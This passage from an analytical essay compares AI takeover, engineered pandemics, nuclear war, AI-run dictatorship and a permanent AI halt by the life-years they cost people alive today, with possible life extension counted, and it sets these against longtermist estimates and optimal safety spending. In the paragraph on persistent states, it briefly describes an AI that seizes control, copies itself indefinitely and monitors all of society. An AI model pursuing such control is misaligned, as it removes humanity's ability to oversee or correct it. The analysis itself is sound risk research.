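The table uses the standard figures to score five illustrative outcomes. Each description stipulates who dies and what the survivors receive. The baseline is a world in which aligned AI gives everyone 1,400 more years of life. The second column counts only deaths, at 40 lost years each, and averages the loss over the whole population. The third column measures how far everyone's remaining years fall short of 1,400. The last column is a rough longtermist score, the share of the total value of humanity's future that would be lost.

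| Outcome | Years lost per head, deaths only | Years lost per head, benefits counted | Share of the long-run future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that kills everyone | 40 | 1,400 | nearly all |
| Takeover that kills a quarter and leaves the rest ordinary lives | 10 | 1,370 | nearly all |
| AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10% | 4 | 140 | 0 to 10% |
| Dictatorship run with AI that shares the benefits | 0 | 0 | from little to nearly all |
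| Permanent halt to AI | 0 | 1,360 | from little to nearly all |

People who survive the less lethal takeover lose 1,360 years each, while those who survive the pandemic lose nothing because they still receive the benefits of aligned AI on schedule.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) explain why a takeover or a dictatorship could matter as much as extinction in the very long run. They look for "persistent states", which the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, but an AI that controlled the world could also last as long as civilization, because it could copy itself indefinitely and monitor all of society. A dictator could give such an AI his own goals and hand power to it before he died.

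The longtermist scores are uncertain. A misaligned AI might settle other planets and fill them with AI workers. Greaves and MacAskill think such workers might have moral status, in which case the long-run value of a takeover would depend on how well their lives went. The takeover is scored "nearly all" on the assumption that those lives would add little value. The range for the pandemic comes from the economic models Alexandrie and Eden examined, in which the population may recover fully or stay smaller for good. The score for the dictatorship depends on how well its subjects live, and the score for the halt depends on what people could achieve without advanced AI.

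### Takeover compared with a pandemic

Counting the lost benefits makes both the lethal takeover and the pandemic 35 times as bad as they look from deaths alone, because anyone who dies in either one loses 1,400 years instead of 40. The takeover kills ten times as many people, so it is still exactly ten times as bad as the pandemic.

Counting lost benefits matters much more for the takeover that kills a quarter of people. By deaths alone, it is 2.5 times as bad as the pandemic, but including the benefits raises this to 9.8 times, because its survivors lose nearly as much as the people it kills.

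This brings the ranking closer to a longtermist's, since both takeovers now rank well above the pandemic and close to each other. But a longtermist who expects humanity to recover fully from the pandemic would consider either takeover far more than ten times as bad. A pandemic that kills 10% of people takes away 10% of everything that living people have to lose, so for someone who counts only existing people, a takeover could be at most ten times as bad, unless it made lives worse than death.

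The change in ranking doesn't require much confidence in life extension. The next table covers a range of probabilities that people would have received the benefits, and also shows how bad a permanent halt would be compared with extinction.

| What the benefits are worth | Takeover that kills a quarter, compared with the pandemic | Halt, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deaths only) | 2.5 times as bad | no loss |
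| 1% chance of 1,400 years | 4.4 times | 25% as bad |
| 10% chance | 8.3 times | 77% |
| 50% chance | 9.6 times | 94% |
| Certain | 9.8 times | 97% |
| Certain, with a 3% discount rate | 4.8 times | 30% |

A 10% chance of life extension is enough to move the less lethal takeover most of the way to being ten times as bad as the pandemic. But the same chance also makes a permanent halt 77% as bad as extinction.

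The comparison with the pandemic also depends on how the AI treats the survivors of a takeover. If it killed a quarter of people but gave the rest 1,400 years of life, the takeover would again be only 2.5 times as bad as the pandemic.

### Where agreement with longtermism ends

If AI were permanently halted, people would go on living much as they do now, but each would miss out on 1,360 years of life if aligned AI would otherwise have been certain. A halt would also remove any risk of AI killing them, so its high score in the table is not enough to show that halting would be a mistake.

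A longtermist might also regret a permanent halt, but because of the future lives it could prevent. In the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill use, conscious digital minds multiply the number of future lives by between 1,000 and a billion, so a halt that ruled out such minds forever could lose most of the lives that might have existed. But humanity would survive and might have a million years ahead of it, so a longtermist has a very strong reason to prefer a halt to extinction. For people alive today, the difference between a halt and extinction is 40 years of life out of 1,400.

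The benefit-sharing dictatorship scores zero because the table counts only years of life lost. If living under it made each year 10% less valuable, it would be as bad for living people as the pandemic. If the dictator gave life extension to only half the population, the average loss would be 680 years. The harm to living people therefore depends mostly on whether the dictator really shares the benefits. They would also have less hope of outliving the dictatorship than people under past dictators did, because life extension could keep the ruler alive too.

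A longtermist would worry about what happens after today's people have died. The dictatorship might treat its first subjects well but still prevent moral or political progress for a million years. A count of existing people's years includes only the part of that loss they live to experience.

Life extension makes this part larger. Without it, human extinction in 2200 would not harm anyone alive today, since even a baby born this year would be long dead. If everyone alive today received life extension and faced a 0.07% annual risk of death, nearly nine in ten would still be alive in 2200, and extinction then would be almost as bad for them as extinction now. But fewer than one in a thousand would be alive in 10,000 years. Extinction at that point would shorten the lives of people alive today by about one year on average, though it would destroy 99% of a million-year future.

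### Setbacks that humanity survives

Shulman and Thornley point out that a disaster isn't an existential catastrophe if humanity ever recovers from it, even after many thousands of years. But if a disaster delays treatments for ageing by only a few decades, everyone who dies in the meantime misses them permanently, even if humanity later recovers.

Suppose a war kills hardly anyone but destroys the world's chip factories and research laboratories, delaying aligned AI by 30 years. For a longtermist who expects humanity to last a million years, the delay is 0.003% of that time and matters little unless the war also changes the rest of history. For people alive today, the delay could be worse than the pandemic. The table gives the loss at the present death rate of 0.76% a year and at the 2.5% rate that Bostrom assumes.

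| Length of the setback | Share of today's people who die first | Years lost per head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% to 22% | 93 to 301 |
| 30 years | 20% to 53% | 259 to 718 |
| 50 years | 32% to 71% | 401 to 970 |

The lower figures are underestimates for long delays because death rates rise with age. But even the lowest estimate for a 30-year setback is nearly twice the 140 years per person lost to the pandemic.

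The gap between takeover and other disasters narrows if those disasters delay AI. The average loss from the pandemic is 140 years only if it doesn't delay AI. If it killed 10% of people and delayed AI by ten years, the average loss would rise to about 224 years at the present death rate. The takeover that kills everyone would then be a little over six times as bad as the pandemic, rather than ten times.

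Concern for people alive today also changes how we assess a ban on AI. A longtermist can regard a 100-year ban as a pause, because later generations could still build aligned AI and enjoy its benefits. But hardly anyone alive today would outlive the ban, so for them it would be almost the same as a permanent one.

### Including the probabilities

One disaster can be worse than another and still deserve less attention if it is much less likely. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. The chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5%, much higher than the 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, because humanity would probably recover. Shulman and Thornley assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion of the fewer than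 9 billion people who will be alive over the next decade.

The table multiplies these chances by the losses for living people. In the table, an AI catastrophe is a takeover that kills half of humanity, in line with Greenblatt's expected death toll, and leaves the survivors with ordinary lives, while an existential pandemic kills everyone. The 7.6% figure for a smaller engineered pandemic is the chance that one kills at least 10% of people by 2100. Shulman and Thornley derive it from forecasts on the website Metaculus.

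| Disaster | Chance | Expected years lost per head, deaths only | Expected years lost per head, benefits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 2.0 | 138 |
| Pandemic that kills everyone | 3% | 1.2 | 42 |
| Pandemic that kills 10% | 7.6% | 0.3 | 11 |
| Nuclear war, survivors later get the benefits | 5% | 1.1 | 39 |
| Nuclear war, survivors never get the benefits | 5% | 1.1 | 69 |

Judged by deaths alone, AI takeover is 1.8 times as important as nuclear war. Counting the lost benefits raises this to 3.5 times if the war's survivors live to receive them. But a war that ruined civilization could also deprive its survivors of life extension, and in that case the figure is only 2 times. For a longtermist using Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, AI is 100 times as important as nuclear war, so counting the lost benefits does little to close the gap between that ranking and one based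 on people alive today.

The probabilities are mostly guesses, and the table assumes each disaster happens soon, while nearly everyone alive today is still living. Ord's figure for AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. If such AI were certain to arrive, the risk would be 20% by the same reasoning, and the figures for takeover would double. Shulman and Thornley expect such AI sooner than Ord did but give a similar overall risk.

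### How large the future might be

If a takeover killed everyone, people alive today would lose about 11.5 trillion life-years. This is small compared with most estimates of the future life-years that longtermists want to protect.

Greaves and MacAskill begin with how long humanity might last, noting that the average mammal species survives for half a million to six million years. Their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion future lives, assuming that humanity lasts a million years and never leaves the Earth, with 10 billion people born each century.

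The number of future lives could be far higher if people settled other planets or created conscious digital minds. In the largest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill consider, digital minds spread across the Milky Way and live 10^45 lives. Such scenarios dominate any average even if they are very unlikely. A one-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate should be at least 10^24 lives. They also test their argument with smaller numbers, because they accept that readers may distrust a case built on tiny chances of speculative outcomes.

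Their estimates are in lives, so the table assumes 70 years per life to compare them with the losses of people alive today.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Compared with 328 billion life-years (deaths only) | Compared with 11.5 trillion life-years (benefits counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10^14 | 21,000 times as large | 600 times |
| Low | 10^18 | 210 million times | 6 million times |
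| Main | 10^24 | 210 trillion times | 6 trillion times |

On the most cautious estimate, which assumes humanity stays on Earth, the stakes for the whole future are 21,000 times those for existing people. Counting the lost benefits reduces this to about 600 times, so the future still outweighs everything that living people could lose. On the main estimate, the lost benefits hardly change the comparison. The stakes for existing people could approach those for the whole future only with something like mass copying of people, and only if the copies counted as the same people.

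### Whether spending decisions need the larger number

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with buying bednets, which save about 0.025 lives from malaria for every $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they call highly conservative, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On their most cautious estimate of how many people will live in the future, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. On the same estimate, $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than bednets do.

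If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the same $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.008 lives, a third as many as bednets. Counting the lost benefits doesn't change this result when a takeover kills everyone, because a child saved from malaria could also receive life extension. But for a takeover that kills a quarter of people, counting the survivors' losses raises the value of $100 spent on prevention from about 0.002 lives to about 0.008.

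A higher probability of catastrophe would make more difference. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, and the money reduced it by the same proportion, $100 would save about 0.08 lives, over three times as many as $100 spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the risk between 1% and 10%. So someone who counts only existing people could prefer AI safety to bednets without appealing to life extension, if the spending is as effective as this calculation assumes.

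Governments in rich countries usually accept a higher cost per life saved than the best global health programmes do, because they value their own citizens' lives very highly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again values an American life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

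That doesn't mean a government should spend $100,000 per person, because the spending might not remove the risk. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones assumes a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life shows that spending 1.8% of income would be worthwhile even on these modest assumptions.

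Jones's full model allows spending to become less effective as it rises. It assumes a single 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, it was optimal to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

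These results give no weight to future generations, and the baseline also leaves out any years that AI might add to people's lives. The next table shows the results when either is included. The results for 1,400-year lives come from putting the standard figures into Jones's formula, and the others are his own.

| What counts | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| People alive today, with lives worth $10 million | 15.8% |
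| People alive today, with lives worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| People alive today, with 1,400-year lives discounted at 1% a year | about 27% |
| People alive today and one future generation of the same size | 29.5% |
| People alive today, with 1,400-year lives and no discounting | about 51% |

Counting every extra year in full makes each life 35 times as valuable but only about triples the best level of spending, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and takes away consumption that people value more. So the ordinary value of people's lives is already enough to justify a very large budget.

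The lost benefits matter more if the risk is low. At a risk of 0.1%, the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if only ordinary lives are at stake. If people would otherwise live for 1,400 years, it is just under 3% of output with a 1% discount rate and about 29% without discounting. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely might therefore need to count the longer lives to justify spending anything, but the amount would then depend heavily on how much they value years in the distant future.

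Jones recognises that it is uncertain how much safety a sum of this size could buy. In Gilson (2026), a Stanford article about the research, he says the right amount is far above present spending, though he can't give an exact figure. One per cent of American output would be more than $310 billion a year. In a presentation of the same work, Jones described a third of 1%, or about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. His definition of existential risk also includes people using AI to design a lethal virus, so his figures are a guide to total spending on AI risk, but not to how the money should be divided between takeover and pandemics.

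### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a more conventional method. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and research on AI safety and governance.

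They claim these measures would cut the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

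These assumptions are cautious, except for the effect on risk, which Shulman and Thornley base on their own judgement rather than data. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, but most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. The calculation therefore supports the whole set of measures better than it supports spending any particular amount on preventing a takeover.

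They also argue that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as governments committed to longtermism. Many of the best ways to prevent existential catastrophes are also good value for saving lives now, so both kinds of government would pay for them. Further spending would achieve less, partly because some measures leave less risk for others to reduce. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

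This makes it plausible that the two policies would overlap, but it doesn't show how closely their effects on risk would match. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap with a graph, but they say that it is not to scale and that the positions of the measures on it are provisional.

They also identify differences between the policies. A government that counted present lives would give more of its budget to preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist one would give more to preventing AI catastrophes and pandemics. A longtermist government would also pay for refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization, because rebuilding might save nearly everything a longtermist cares about. But a refuge for 82,000 people would save only 0.001% of those now alive. Giving its occupants 1,400 years each instead of 40 wouldn't change that share, so the lost benefits are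 no special reason to build one.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for future generations. An average contribution of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. A survey they cite provides some evidence that people could come to share this concern. In the survey, 23% of people thought human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

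Shulman and Thornley warn that a strongly longtermist government might regulate new technology so strictly that present citizens miss out on cures and longer lives. Strict rules look much more harmful when these lost benefits are counted, so counting them strengthens the case for spending money on safety more than the case for delaying AI.
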